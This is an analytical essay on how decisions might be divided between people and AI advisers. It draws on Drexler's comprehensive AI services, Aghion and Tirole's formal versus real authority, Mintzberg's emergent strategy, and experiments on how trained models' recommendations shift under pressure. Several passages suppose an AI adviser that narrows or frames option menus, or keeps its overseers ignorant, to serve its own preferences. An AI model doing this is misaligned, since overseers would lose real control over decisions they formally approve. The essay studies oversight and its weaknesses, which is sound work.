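# Dividing strategic and tactical decisions between people and AI advisers

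## The question and Drexler's argument

One question in AI governance is how to divide decisions between people and AI advisers when the AI systems give better advice than people could work out for themselves. For example, a missile-defence system may have only seconds to launch an interceptor at an incoming warhead, so its operators let the computer fire without asking them. A government choosing its defence policy for the next ten years has months to think. It might consult a far more capable computer about budgets, alliances and weapons, but ministers make the choice.

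The ministers have an AI adviser, a system that proposes options or forecasts their effects while a person chooses. The missile crew have gone further and delegated, which means they let an AI system decide and act without approving each decision. Launching the interceptor is a tactical decision, a choice of action within a plan already set. Setting defence policy is a strategic decision, a choice of aims or of a long-term plan that constrains many later decisions. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report written at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, Eric Drexler argued that competition will push people to hand tactical decisions to machines but gives them little reason to hand over strategic ones.

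### Tools and agents

An older debate was about whether AI systems should act at all. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Holden Karnofsky (2012), a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised a research group concerned with AI risk for neglecting the difference between "tool" AI, which informs, and "agent" AI, which acts. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores several routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. The driver can ignore that route or change the settings. In a passage quoted in Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Karnofsky wrote out both kinds of system as two-step programs. Both first calculate which action would most increase some quantity. The tool then summarises the calculation for its user, including the likely results and other high-scoring actions, while the agent carries the action out. Programmers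 can build the tool wherever they can separate the calculation from the step that follows, and Karnofsky thought the tool should be the default picture of general AI.

In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Eliezer Yudkowsky answered on the research group's behalf that most software acts without anyone's approval. A computer reallocates its memory, a car adjusts its fuel mix and a trading program executes orders within microseconds. People overestimate how often software needs their approval because the software that does is the part they see. He also doubted that approval is worth much when the person cannot check the plan. For example, if a program proposes a DNA sequence whose protein will cure cancer, nobody can verify unaided that the protein will fold as predicted. But Yudkowsky admitted that he had made little progress in saying precisely what people gain by having a machine's plan go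 through a human. Gwern's own objection was that agents will outcompete tools.

Karnofsky distinguished between AI that informs and AI that acts. Drexler would let machines act on many bounded tasks, but would limit them to informing people at the top of the hierarchy, where people choose strategies.

### The premises of section 27

Drexler makes the case in section 27 of the report, in about three pages. He offers examples and no data, so the argument is only as good as its premises:

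1. Where AI systems make better decisions than people, counting both speed and quality, competition drives people to let the systems decide.
2. Speed matters a great deal in tactical action and little in choosing a strategy.
3. A system able to make excellent decisions can suggest excellent options.
4. People can choose among options without losing swift response, and surprises that demand an instant change of strategy are rare.
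5. Ceding higher and higher decisions adds risk for a shrinking benefit, so senior people will keep their authority.

From these Drexler concludes that competition gives people little incentive to transfer strategic decisions to AI systems.

Drexler concedes in premise 1 that quality as well as speed is a reason to leave decisions to machines. His only reservation is that the benefits of each, and the harm from errors, vary by application. On its own, this premise would support handing over strategy as well as tactics once machines became the better strategists, so his argument needs the other four premises to rule that out.

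Drexler's examples of tasks that require speed are controlling vehicles, launching defensive missiles and high-frequency trading, where a competitor who declines to use AI control may lose. Strategies, by contrast, guide actions over long periods. His main example is the nuclear strategy of the United States, which planners have developed and revised over decades, yet which provides for a swift and overwhelming counterstrike. The need for fast action is therefore no reason to hurry the choice of strategy.

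The remaining issue is quality, since a machine might choose better strategies than any minister even when there is no hurry. Premise 3 is Drexler's only answer to this. If the system can find the best strategy, it can list it alongside other good ones, and the government benefits from the machine's reasoning without giving up the choice.

Drexler wants the system to produce a list of options rather than a single recommendation, because nobody can tell it exactly what people value. To pick one best strategy, it would need a common scale for weighing money, lives and diplomatic standing. To draw up a list, it can use the Pareto criterion, which removes an option if another is at least as good on every count and better on at least one. If plan A costs less than plan B, carries less risk and protects as many people, the system removes plan B. If plan C costs more than plan A but protects more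 people, both stay on the list, and the minister has to decide what the extra protection is worth. Drexler's 2018 talk, also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, gives a military example. The top decision-maker tells the planning system not to guess, and asks for options that make different trade-offs between the effect on opposing forces, the danger to civilians and the reaction of international opinion.

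When plans are judged on several criteria, a very large number can survive the Pareto test. Somebody or something must then cut them down to an option menu, the set of courses of action that an adviser puts before the person who chooses. Drexler leaves open in section 27 who makes that cut. He does say that advisers need not design their proposals to induce any particular choice, a claim he defends elsewhere in the report.

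Drexler gives three reasons for premise 4, which deals with emergencies. First, events that call for a large, unplanned change of strategy at superhuman speed should be rare, particularly for leaders who have already had superb strategic advice. Second, when time runs short, a leader can make a quick gut choice from a menu of presumably excellent options. Third, people can approve strategies that allow great flexibility in extraordinary circumstances.

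These reasons are not equally good. Past advice does make some surprises less likely, though a rival with equally good advisers will look for the surprises that remain. A gut choice keeps the decision formally human, but in those few seconds the person seems to contribute little beyond a check against something plainly repugnant. If flexibility under extraordinary circumstances means that the machine may change the strategy itself, then people have still delegated a strategic decision, though in advance and with conditions. Drexler leaves room for such exceptional cases, since he says only that a substantial incentive for *routine* relinquishment of strategic control is unlikely.

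In premise 5, Drexler claims that with higher-level decisions, mistakes do more damage while the machine's advantage over a well-advised person becomes slight. He limits this claim to situations where people lack high confidence that AI systems will consistently choose in line with human preferences. If people gained that confidence, the risk of letting AI systems decide would shrink too. He also predicts that senior decision-makers will keep their authority unless someone forcibly dislodges them, perhaps because they have lost the trust of more powerful people. This exception may matter more than his half-sentence on it suggests, since competition also works through a board of directors that removes a chief executive for ignoring the machine's advice. He adds that people normally revise long-term strategies as they go, which makes human choice safer because a poor choice from the menu need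 not bind them for long.

### Many services instead of one agent

Section 27 is part of Drexler's larger account of how advanced AI will develop. He describes a growing stock of AI services, a model he calls comprehensive AI services, whereas much earlier writing on AI risk pictured superintelligence as a single agent that plans and acts in pursuit of its goals. Each service performs a task that people want done, in bounded time and with bounded resources. One of his standard examples is a translation system, which may draw on enormous knowledge of history or chemistry without pursuing anything beyond the translation. As developers automate AI research, the stock comes to include the service of developing new services, and Drexler holds that this amounts to general intelligence with no general agent at the centre.

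Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2019) of the report describes what this would look like. Strategy services could run presidential campaigns, steer large companies and advise governments, each far better at its task than any human, but the campaign service couldn't design a rocket. Alexander compares them to the car, the crane and the gun. Evolution had to fit running, lifting and fighting into one body, while engineers did better by building a separate machine for each.

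Some services would still be agents, but Drexler wants to keep their tasks bounded. In the 2018 talk, he said he was inclined to call any system an agent if it plans, interacts with the world, and is best thought of as directed toward goals. Self-driving cars meet this definition.

Two of the premises depend on this setting. Premise 3 requires an adviser that lists the options honestly, and an agent with its own plans could omit options that conflicted with them. Drexler expects services to have no such plans, and he expects people to have rival services criticise one another's proposals. Premise 4's claim that surprises are rare depends on preparation. In Drexler's security scenarios, the defenders have used AI services well before any attack and can give their systems a very large advantage in intelligence gathering, planning and forces. A government that adopted AI advice long after its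 rival did would not be in that position.

Drexler also does not treat this setting as inevitable. He says the technology that supports comprehensive services would also let someone build a superintelligent agent, and he offers his model partly as a description of how developers already work and partly as advice about how they should. Alexander found the model attractive but had some doubts. One was about strategy: a system planning a defence against nuclear attack has few past cases to learn from, so it would need something like general common sense. According to Alexander, Drexler answers that even a system with a broad model of the world and the ability to learn on the fly can be a service. Alexander also suspected that there will eventually be pressure to build an agent if it would get more done than a person reviewing a machine's plans.

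### Later versions of the argument

Large language models learn from huge bodies of text and can draft a battle plan as readily as a translation, so they do not fit well into a picture of narrow services. Drexler's *The Open Agency Model* (2023) revises that picture to include them. An "open agency" is an arrangement of roles in which some models generate many alternative plans, others criticise and compare them, others carry out the chosen plan in bounded steps with schedules and budgets, and separate monitors report on the results. A large model of arbitrary ability can fill any or all of these roles. The strategy service in Alexander's example could not have designed the rocket, but the adviser in the 2023 version might be able to do everything, and remains an adviser only because people have given it that role.

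The line between tactics and strategy also reappears there in another form. Drexler thinks a single agent that both plans and acts is efficient and harmless enough for tasks such as driving or playing a board game, in which one person makes decisions quickly. Building a factory or developing a drug requires many skills coordinated over time. For that kind of work, he thinks merging planning, strategic choice, execution and auditing into one opaque process has serious drawbacks and only seems simpler.

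Drexler's most recent restatement, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, still leaves the choice to people but gives them more help. Competing models propose plans, people choose among them with the aid of AI systems that identify problems and clarify trade-offs, and specialised systems carry out bounded tasks. In section 27 machines supplied the options, and in the new version they also help people judge them. This addresses the worry that a minister could not assess the plans alone, but it also gives the minister a second body of advice to rely on. Drexler replies that people can trust the whole arrangement, with its rival proposers, critics and monitors, even where no single component deserves trust.

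In the same essay he argues that competition itself may weaken. In 2019 he took competitive pressure as given and asked which decisions it would affect. He now reasons that if AI could multiply the world's resources a thousandfold, the fight over shares would matter less. This assumes, as he says, that utility grows with the logarithm of resources. To illustrate, if a country holds half of today's resources and keeps its half while the total grows a thousandfold, it gains ln 1000, or about 6.9 units of utility. Raising its share of the enlarged total from 50 to 90 per cent adds only ln 1.8, or about 0.6. Endangering the growth to gain the larger share would therefore be a bad gamble unless the risk were small. Drexler acknowledges that abundance does not make a country safe from a hostile neighbour, so he also calls for verification and effective defences. His argument gives governments a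 reason to be less desperate for every advantage, but it does not establish that they will see things that way.

### What opponents deny

Opponents argue that people will no longer really choose among the machine's proposals once its judgement is better than theirs. They say a person who cannot improve on the advice will either be replaced by a faster process or simply approve what the machine proposes.

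Tempo (how fast people must decide for a decision to be useful) and delay cost (what they lose while they deliberate) test premises 2 and 4. Premise 3 depends on evaluability, which is how well a person can tell good advice from bad before acting on it, and on whether formal authority (the recognised right to make or veto a decision) still brings real authority (effective control over the outcome). In premise 5, the benefits of delegation are weighed against divergence loss, which is what a person loses because the AI system's choices differ from those the person would endorse. Competition tests both premise 1 and the conclusion, because the pressure that Drexler accepts for tactics might also produce upward delegation, the spread of delegation from tactical decisions to strategic ones.

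## What makes a decision strategic or tactical

Drexler does not define "tactical" or "strategic" in section 27. His examples are easy to sort, because launching a defensive missile is quick, narrow and routine, while setting nuclear policy is slow, broad and rare. Many other decisions mix these traits. For example, a company may have one night to decide on a merger that will shape it for thirty years.

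### From the commander to the firm

"Strategy" and "tactics" were originally military words. *A Formal Theory of Strategy* (Van den Steen, 2013) points out that strategy meant the decisions under the overall commander's authority. Modern writers distinguish several levels of command. At the tactical level, units pursue short-term objectives within one area and one mission (Hagos, El Alami and Rawat, 2024, *AI-Driven Human-Autonomy Teaming in Tactical Operations*). At the strategic level, leaders set long-term goals and allocate resources among missions. At the operational level, between these two, a commander coordinates the forces in a whole theatre of war so that separate battles serve one campaign. *Agile, Antifragile, Artificial–Intelligence–Enabled Command and Control* (Simpson, El Sawah and colleagues, 2021) also refers to a grand-strategic level, which concerns the objectives of the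 government as a whole. For example, a lieutenant picks the side from which to attack a hill, a general decides whether the hill is worth a battle, and a cabinet decides whether to stay in the war.

These levels are based on the rank of the person who usually makes a decision, which doesn't explain why the decision belongs at that rank. Van den Steen, citing the management scholar Pankaj Ghemawat, mentions that even Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war, appealed to common usage instead of explaining which decisions are strategic.

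Van den Steen, of Harvard Business School, defines strategy as "the smallest set of (core) choices to optimally guide the other choices". Joshua Gans applies this theory to AI in *AI as strategist* (2026), and explains that a strategy need not spell out every action, as long as it fixes the choices that shape the rest. For example, a retailer's decision to compete on low cost guides many of the choices its buyers, store designers and hiring managers make, while its decision about which lamps to use in the stores guides almost none of them.

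In Van den Steen's model, several people each make one choice that affects a common project. The project earns

Π = Σ αₖIₖ + Σ γₖₗIₖₗ

The first sum runs over the choices and the second over pairs of choices. Iₖ is 1 if choice k is right on its own and 0 if it is wrong, and αₖ is how much that matters. Iₖₗ is 1 if choices k and l fit together and 0 if they do not, and γₖₗ is how much the fit matters. Each person knows only the facts about their own task. A strategist can pay to investigate some of the choices and then announces a few of them before everyone decides. Van den Steen calls a decision strategic to the degree that the strategist, acting optimally, is likely to investigate or announce it.

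Suppose one manager of a hotel chain chooses which guests to attract and another chooses the design of the rooms. Let each α be 1 and γ be 5. If the first picks business travellers and the second picks family suites, each choice may be the best in isolation, but they do not fit together, and the chain earns 1 + 1 = 2. If the first manager instead acts as strategist and announces that the chain will target business travellers, and the second designs small rooms with desks to match, the chain earns 1 + 5 = 6, although the second has given up the best stand-alone design.

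In Van den Steen's model, if there are 1,000 choices, all linked to one another as strongly as in the hotel example, and investigation is free, the best strategy usually contains only six or seven of them. If real organisations were like this, people could make the strategic decisions themselves and delegate more than 99 per cent of all decisions. But Van den Steen assumes that the strategist already knows how much each choice and each link matters. A manager dividing 1,000 decisions with an AI system may not know this, and so may not be able to tell which six or seven to keep.

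Strategic choices also need not be the most general ones. Van den Steen says that "maximise shareholder value" is usually a poor strategic choice because everyone already expected it, so it gives no guidance. A decision not to serve an attractive group of customers can be highly strategic because nobody would have guessed it. If a board reserved only the goal of maximising value and delegated everything else, it would be delegating the strategy, even though it had kept the most general decision.

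### The properties that people bundle together

In everyday use, "strategic" covers much more than guidance. People expect a strategic decision to be rare, high-stakes and hard to reverse, with a long time horizon. They expect slow feedback and disagreement about what would count as success. They also expect the decision to constrain many others. *Teaching Students How to Make Strategic Choices* (2024) describes constraints on the organisation's other current decisions, on the choices of outsiders such as customers and rivals, and on decisions far in the future.

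A long horizon often suggests low urgency, but the two are separate properties. Drexler's argument depends only on low urgency, high stakes and ambiguous criteria.

| Property | Typical tactical decision | Typical strategic decision | Does Drexler's argument need it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | High | Low | Yes: people need time to compare options |
| Stakes | Low | High | Yes: they make a machine's errors costly |
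| Criteria for success | Clear | Ambiguous | Yes: they leave people something to decide |
| Time horizon | Short | Long | No, except as a sign of low urgency |
| Reversibility | Easy to correct | Hard to undo | No: he expects people to revise strategies |
| Frequency | High | Low | No |
| Feedback | Quick | Slow | No |
| Later decisions constrained | Few | Many | No, except where this raises the stakes |

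Drexler's reasons do not all apply when a decision has some of these properties but not others. The overnight merger has high stakes, ambiguous criteria and a thirty-year horizon, but it is urgent. If a rival bidder lets an AI system decide within minutes, a company that deliberates until morning may lose the deal. Drexler claims that speed matters little in choosing a strategy, but it would matter to that company, whether or not we call the decision strategic.

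Other decisions are slow and important but have fairly clear criteria. An airline can gain or lose enormous sums by signing contracts that fix its future fuel price. But Van den Steen says this decision is usually not strategic, because it follows from the airline's need for cash and does not guide other choices, such as which passengers to attract. Drexler's test gives a mixed result. The airline has time to consider its options, and a mistake would be expensive. But if its managers have already settled how much risk they will accept and at what price, they have little left to weigh, and a system that has forecast fuel costs well for years could sign the contracts itself. The remaining reason to keep a person in charge is the risk of a large error, and that reason weakens as the system's record improves.

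Reversibility is harder to reconcile with Drexler's view. People often call a decision strategic because they cannot take it back, while Drexler says they can usually revise a long-term strategy. But a government that dismantles its only shipyard or a company that sells its main patent cannot undo the decision. People have more reason to keep such decisions themselves, since a machine's mistake would be permanent, but their own mistake would be permanent too, so they also have more reason to want the best possible judgement.

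### Four hard cases

A nuclear counterstrike is tactical in that it is a choice of action within a plan already set, and a president may have only minutes to order it. In other respects it is strategic, because hardly any decision has higher stakes, nobody can undo the strike, and the president cannot get better at it through practice. In Drexler's account of nuclear strategy, the strike is a pre-authorised response, a fast action that people approved in advance for stated conditions. Someone or something must still judge in those minutes whether the conditions hold, such as whether a radar screen shows real missiles or a fault. There is a case for giving that judgement to a machine because it is urgent, and to a person because the stakes are so high.

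The second case is a soldier at a checkpoint who has three seconds to decide whether to fire at a car that hasn't slowed down. He fires and kills a family. Within a week the host government orders the foreign troops to leave. The soldier is junior, the decision is urgent and his mission is only to guard a road, but his shot ends a campaign. Simpson and colleagues write that decisions in theatre-level command have second- and third-order strategic effects that are nearly impossible to predict or reverse. A private at a checkpoint can foresee even less. Most checkpoint shootings don't change a war, and nobody can tell beforehand which one will.

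The third case involves a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits software with little supervision. Suppose a manager asks it to build a booking system for one hotel. On the first day, it chooses a database design that assumes every price is in a single currency. The choice takes seconds and looks like a technical detail. A year later, the company wants to expand abroad, but thousands of lines of code depend on that assumption. Anyone could easily have reversed the decision on the first day, but undoing it would now take too much work.

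Van den Steen's theory helps explain what went wrong. He says that a technical choice buried deep in a product's design can determine whether a company succeeds and still not be strategic, because an important choice does not necessarily guide others. The database design is different because so many later choices have to fit it. The published version of *A Formal Theory of Strategy* widened his definition to include choices that "force" others as well as those that guide them. The agent's design did force later choices, although nobody intended it as a strategy. It ended up limiting the company's plans for expansion, which should have guided the design.

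The last case is a bank that lets an AI system approve or refuse small loans. Each decision is quick, affects one household and follows a clear criterion, the chance of repayment. If 10,000 self-employed people apply in a year, and the system refuses them 5 percentage points more often than the bank's loan officers used to, 500 more of them go without a loan that year. The bank has in effect adopted a policy of lending less to the self-employed, though no one there proposed it. The same can happen when a company uses AI to screen job applicants. The bank's feedback is also poorer than it looks, because it learns whether its borrowers repay but not whether the people it refused would have.

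### Relative levels and emergent strategy

These cases support a more general objection, that "strategic" and "tactical" describe only where a decision stands in relation to others. Capturing a town may be a battalion commander's main aim but only one move in the general's campaign. In Van den Steen's model, likewise, the strategist's announced choices form trees, and a choice in the middle of a tree follows the one above it and guides those below. He also notes that high-level choices, such as being a low-cost company, often serve as objectives for the lower levels of an organisation.

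If "strategic" and "tactical" are purely relative terms, a rule that machines may decide only tactics offers little protection. A company could first delegate the choice of advertisements, which is tactical to the marketing director. The next year it could delegate the marketing plan, which is tactical to the chief executive, and then the business plan, which is tactical to the owners. The company would have followed the rule at every step, and machines would be making its highest-level decisions.

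In Van den Steen's theory, how strategic a decision is depends on its links with other decisions and on how much people learn from it, so a choice is not strategic just because a chief executive makes it. He observes that many of a chief executive's choices are not strategic at all. But his definition is a matter of degree, and he does not say how strategic a decision must be before people should refuse to delegate it.

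Henry Mintzberg's work raises a different problem, since it suggests that a strategy may not come from any single decision. Mintzberg (1979) defined a strategy as "a pattern in a stream of decisions". The strategy is deliberate if people intended the pattern before it appeared, and emergent if the pattern appeared without that intention or despite a different one. Mintzberg thought almost all strategies were at least partly emergent. To find such patterns, he studied what organisations did, usually over three or four decades and in one case over a century and a half, according to the description of his book *Tracking Strategies*. *Of strategies, deliberate and emergent* (Mintzberg and Waters, 1985) places real strategies along a continuum from deliberate to emergent.

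The loan policy is an emergent strategy in this sense. If Mintzberg is right, whoever makes the stream of small decisions also makes some of the strategy, so a bank that delegates only tactical decisions still delegates part of its strategy. The Institute for Manufacturing's *Mintzberg's 5 Ps for Strategy* explains that plans may go unrealised while patterns form that nobody planned, so the bank's official plan may have no effect. The directors could then lose real authority over whom the bank serves while still having formal authority over the plan.

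Some management scholars reject this use of the word. *Contesting Mintzberg's five Ps for strategy* argues that "strategy as pattern" fails as a definition and has done more harm than good, as has the idea that any decision can be more or less strategic. Van den Steen takes a middle position, that a strategy guides people towards a pattern but may be a single choice. Drexler could agree with the critics and call the loan policy merely an unintended result of tactics. That would settle what to call the policy, but 500 people would still be without loans because of it, and no person would have chosen it.

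### Drawing the line by stakes and reversibility

A better reply for Drexler's defenders is to stop using rank to separate strategic from tactical decisions. Before delegating a decision, people could ask how much harm a mistake might do and how hard it would be to undo. If the harm could be great and hard to undo, a person decides, even if the decision looks like a technical detail or would normally fall to someone junior. This prevents the step-by-step delegation of the company's plans, because a plan that could bankrupt the company is just as dangerous when the owners regard it as tactical. The test is still partly relative, since a loss that would ruin a shop is trivial to a bank, so people must also say whose losses count.

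Ghemawat argued that managers should treat irreversible choices as the strategic ones. Van den Steen disagrees, using an example that Ghemawat had written about. Around 1985, the American brewer Coors had to decide whether to build a large brewery on the East Coast. Building it would be hard to reverse, but it made sense only if Coors wanted to sell nationally rather than regionally. The choice of territory was therefore the strategic one, and it should have guided the decision to build. In Van den Steen's model, making a decision irreversible makes the decisions closely linked to it more strategic, but not the decision itself.

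He asks which decisions should guide the others, while Drexler's defenders ask which ones people should keep. The brewery example still shows that their criterion is too narrow. If an AI system had already chosen a national strategy and the company had organised its sales around it, executives who kept only the final vote on the brewery would have had little left to decide. People therefore need to keep the earlier decisions that effectively determine an irreversible one, even when they are easy to reverse in theory.

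With this amendment, the distinction gives the decision to counterstrike to a person. This answer is clearer than the one based on urgency, but the person may take longer to decide than the country can safely wait. Planning in advance can shorten the delay while still leaving a person to make the final judgement about whether an attack is real.

At the checkpoint, the distinction applies both to the rules for firing and to the shot itself. Officers have months to write the rules and can consider how a mistake would affect the whole campaign, so they should not leave that work to a machine. It is harder to settle whether a machine may decide to fire. If the army replaced the soldier with an armed robot, a strict reading would forbid the robot to fire without a person's approval, since nobody can undo a death. The same reading would also rule out automatic launches in Drexler's own example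 of defensive missiles. An interceptor launched at a false radar signal may waste only the interceptor, but one launched at an airliner kills everyone on board. People who want automatic missile defence must accept some irreversible risk for the sake of speed, or restrict the system to places and times without airliners.

The line between strategic and tactical decisions works best for the coding agent. A rule based on rank would let the agent choose the database, because choosing databases is a programmer's job. A rule based on how hard the choice would be to undo a year later would make the agent first ask whether the company might ever charge in another currency. The manager could answer that in a minute without understanding databases. But the agent has to recognise that the question matters, so the manager depends on its judgement about which decisions to hand back.

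The line between strategic and tactical decisions fails when the bank applies it to one loan at a time, because every refusal is minor and the bank could reconsider it. The bank has to apply the line to the rule that produces the refusals. It can change that rule tomorrow, but the change won't recover a shop that a refused applicant has already lost to another buyer. This situation suits what Mintzberg and Waters call an "umbrella" strategy, in which leaders set boundaries and let others act freely within them. The directors could limit how far refusal rates may drift for any group of applicants and inspect the totals every month. They would still have to choose which groups to count, and if they compared only neighbourhoods, they could miss a rise in refusals among the self-employed.

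## Who decides when a person signs what a machine proposes

Suppose the bank's directors reserve every change in lending policy for themselves. An AI adviser sends them a proposal with 200 pages of analysis, they have one afternoon to read it, and they approve it. They could have refused, but it would be odd to say they worked out the policy or compared it with alternatives.

Economists have studied the same situation with human subordinates. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, explain why people with formal authority, the right to decide, may lack real authority over the outcome. They point out that shareholders have limited control over a company's board, top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often rubber-stamp projects from the divisions below them. People at each level could overrule their subordinates but usually don't, because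 the subordinates know more and want roughly the same things.

### A model of approval

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a boss and a subordinate can carry out one of several projects, or none. The projects look alike at first, though each person would find at least one of them disastrous. The boss puts effort into investigating. With probability E she learns what every project would yield, and otherwise she learns nothing. The subordinate also investigates, and learns the payoffs with probability e. He then recommends the project he likes best, and the boss decides.

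If the boss has learned the payoffs, she picks the option she prefers, whatever the subordinate recommended. If only the subordinate has learned them, she approves his proposal, because it is probably worth something to her and choosing blindly could be disastrous. If neither has learned them, they do nothing. The subordinate therefore determines the outcome with probability (1 − E)e, where E is the probability that the boss has learned the payoffs and e is the probability that the subordinate has. This measures his real authority.

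Now suppose the directors are the boss, the AI adviser is the subordinate, and the adviser almost always understands the options (e = 0.95). If the directors usually understand them too (E = 0.9), the adviser has real authority over 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095 of decisions, or fewer than one in ten. If the directors seldom understand them (E = 0.1), the share rises to 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855, or about six in seven, even though the directors have the same formal authority in both cases.

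The cost to the directors depends on how far the adviser's preferences match theirs. Aghion and Tirole call this congruence and write it as α. If the directors' favourite project would yield B, the adviser's favourite yields them αB on average. Leaving out the cost of investigating, the directors can expect

EB + (1 − E)eαB

If they also gave the adviser the formal right to decide, it would choose whenever it understood the options, and they could expect eαB + (1 − e)EB. The formal right is worth the difference between the two amounts to them, Ee(1 − α)B, if E and e stay the same. In the table, B is 100 and e is 0.95.

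| Chance that the directors understand the options (E) | Congruence (α) | Adviser's real authority | Directors' expected payoff | Value of keeping the formal right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.095 | 98.6 | 8.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.095 | 93.8 | 51.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.855 | 87.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.855 | 44.2 | 5.7 |

Directors who understand very little still do well if the adviser's goals are close to their own. If the goals are further apart, the directors' payoff falls by about half, and their right to refuse recovers little of the loss because they seldom know when to use it. Formal authority matters only when both sides understand the options and disagree.

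A better adviser also gives the directors less reason to study the options. In the model, the gain from understanding them is (1 − αe)B. With α at 0.9, improving the adviser from e = 0.5 to e = 0.95 cuts this gain from 55 to 14.5. This can happen even if the directors are neither lazy nor gullible, although people may also follow machine advice too readily. Overload and urgency have a similar effect, because they leave the boss less time to investigate. Aghion and Tirole mention company directors who get involved only when the annual report arrives, by which time they usually have to accept it.

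A boss who cannot rank the projects may still find her veto useful. Aghion and Tirole describe a case in which one of the plausible projects would cause her a loss, so she can refuse to sign anything until the subordinate proves that his proposal isn't that one. Similarly, the bank's directors could demand proof that a lending policy would not leave the bank insolvent in a recession. They would then adopt only safe policies, but the adviser would still decide which ones. This method requires evidence that the directors can check for themselves. In Yudkowsky's example of a protein, nobody can verify the proposal unaided.

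Aghion and Tirole's main reason for giving a subordinate formal authority is that he works harder when the boss cannot overrule him. An AI system presumably analyses lending policy just as thoroughly either way, so the directors would not gain this benefit by giving up their right to overrule it. This difference between AI advisers and human subordinates supports Drexler's argument.

The model also shows why a subordinate might keep his boss ignorant. Before anyone investigates, he may have information that would make her investigation easier. Sharing it helps him only if β, the fraction of his best payoff that he gets from her favourite project, is greater than e. When e is 0.95, their interests must almost coincide before he wants her to understand more. Drexler expects AI services to have no such interests. But if training gave a system preferences that its users did not share, the same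 calculation could apply to it.

Aghion and Tirole's account of which decisions firms delegate fits Drexler's prediction fairly well. Headquarters traditionally keeps long-term investment, advertising and bargaining with unions, and lets divisions handle manufacturing and purchasing. They explain this by congruence, or how closely a division manager's interests match the firm's, since the manager's favourite investment may be bad for the rest of the firm. They also predict that a boss will keep the decisions she knows well from experience. That reason would weaken if an AI system came to understand the bank's core business better than its directors did.

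### Levels of automation

Engineers usually describe the division of work between people and machines with a graded scale. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offers a framework for deciding which of four functions to automate and how far: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Designers can set each function anywhere between fully manual and fully automatic. A missile-defence battery that fires without human approval is automatic in all four. The bank's adviser gathers the loan records, analyses them and selects a policy, while people carry out the policy and have the right to stop the process before that step.

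*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) presents a newer scale that ranks agents by the role left to the user. The user's five possible roles, in order of increasing agent autonomy, are operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The paper treats autonomy as a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. Drexler's proposal depends on this separation, because he wants people to confine systems of any ability to advising on strategy.

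The bank's directors are approvers whether they understand nine proposals in ten or only one, so the adviser's real authority can rise from 0.095 to 0.855 without moving the system up the scale. The order of the levels can also mislead. Aghion and Tirole discuss an arrangement in which a subordinate acts without prior approval, but the boss can stop him later at some cost. A director who watches lending closely and can halt a policy within a day is only an observer, yet she may control more of what the bank does than an approver who signs every policy unread.

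### Control of the option menu

An adviser can influence the directors' choice of lending policy even when they keep the power to approve it. Suppose forty policies pass the Pareto test, and the adviser shows the directors three. If they would have preferred one of the other thirty-seven, they may never find out. The adviser's wording can also affect their choice. "Approves 92 per cent of applicants" sounds better than "turns away 800 families in every 10,000", though the two mean the same if each application comes from one family. And if a policy takes effect on Monday unless the directors object, the adviser's proposal goes through whenever they are too busy to meet.

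Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, argues that a system which proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even when managers still formally approve the decisions. He also considers the role of the company that trained the system. The bank can write its own instructions for the adviser, but if it rents the model from a vendor, it cannot change the training that shaped the model's recommendations. Some of the real authority over lending may therefore belong to people at the vendor who have never thought about the bank.

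Park defines the behavioural feasible set as the range of recommendations a model can realistically produce under the vendor's training. More exactly, let p₀ be the probabilities with which the model recommends each action when the question is neutral, and p the probabilities after the user adds some context. The feasible set contains every p for which

D(p ‖ p₀) ≤ κ

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, and κ is the largest divergence that training allows. If a model recommends an option 90 per cent of the time, bringing it to indifference requires a κ of at least 0.51. The minimum rises to 1.61 at 99 per cent and 2.76 at 99.9 per cent.

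To see how flexible real models are, Park wrote twenty business dilemmas with two options each. In one, tests at a food factory show contamination below the legal limit but rising. The company can keep producing while monitoring it, or halt production until it finds the source. In every dilemma, Park expected a vendor's training to favour option B, which here is the halt. He asked each question neutrally and then with one of three added pressures: duty to shareholders, a financial crisis or competition from rivals. He collected fifty answers per version from small models by OpenAI and Anthropic, and from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B before and after the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant.

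Under neutral questioning, the raw Llama model favoured option B in ten of the twenty dilemmas. The trained version did so in nineteen, and the two commercial models in all twenty. Park then counted how often pressure moved a model from mostly recommending B to mostly recommending A. This happened in 66.7 per cent of cases for raw Llama, 8.8 per cent for trained Llama, 25 per cent for OpenAI's model and 1.7 per cent (one case in sixty) for Anthropic's.

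In a second test, the two Llama versions ranked five groups by priority in decisions such as cutting costs or moving a factory. The raw model put shareholders first in 69 per cent of its answers, and the trained model did so in 28 per cent. The share of answers that put customers first rose from 8 per cent to 42 per cent with training. Overall, training barely made the rankings more even-handed. A firm that switched from one version to the other would get advice with different priorities, without anyone at the firm having decided to change them.

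These results support the claim that training influences advice on matters of value, but Park goes further and concludes that better prompting cannot solve the problem. He deliberately kept his prompts simple, and a company would normally explain much more about its situation than a sentence on shareholders or bankruptcy. He also cannot observe κ, so he infers it from how stubborn the models are. Some of that stubbornness may be good judgement, since a financial crisis is a poor reason to sell food with rising contamination. No people took part in the experiments, so they don't show how often managers would have accepted the recommendations.

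Drexler could also object that Park made the models pick one option, whereas his adviser would list both and leave the food company to choose. Listing every option helps when there are only two, but if the adviser had to narrow forty policies to three, the model's built-in priorities could affect which three the directors see.

### Handing off trust and handing off decisions

In its draft *Types of Handoff to AIs*, the AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios about advanced AI, distinguishes handing off trust from handing off decisions. People hand off trust when they put AI systems in a position to do them serious harm and rely on the systems not to. They hand off decisions when AI systems decide autonomously, or when a person is formally involved but in practice does whatever the systems recommend.

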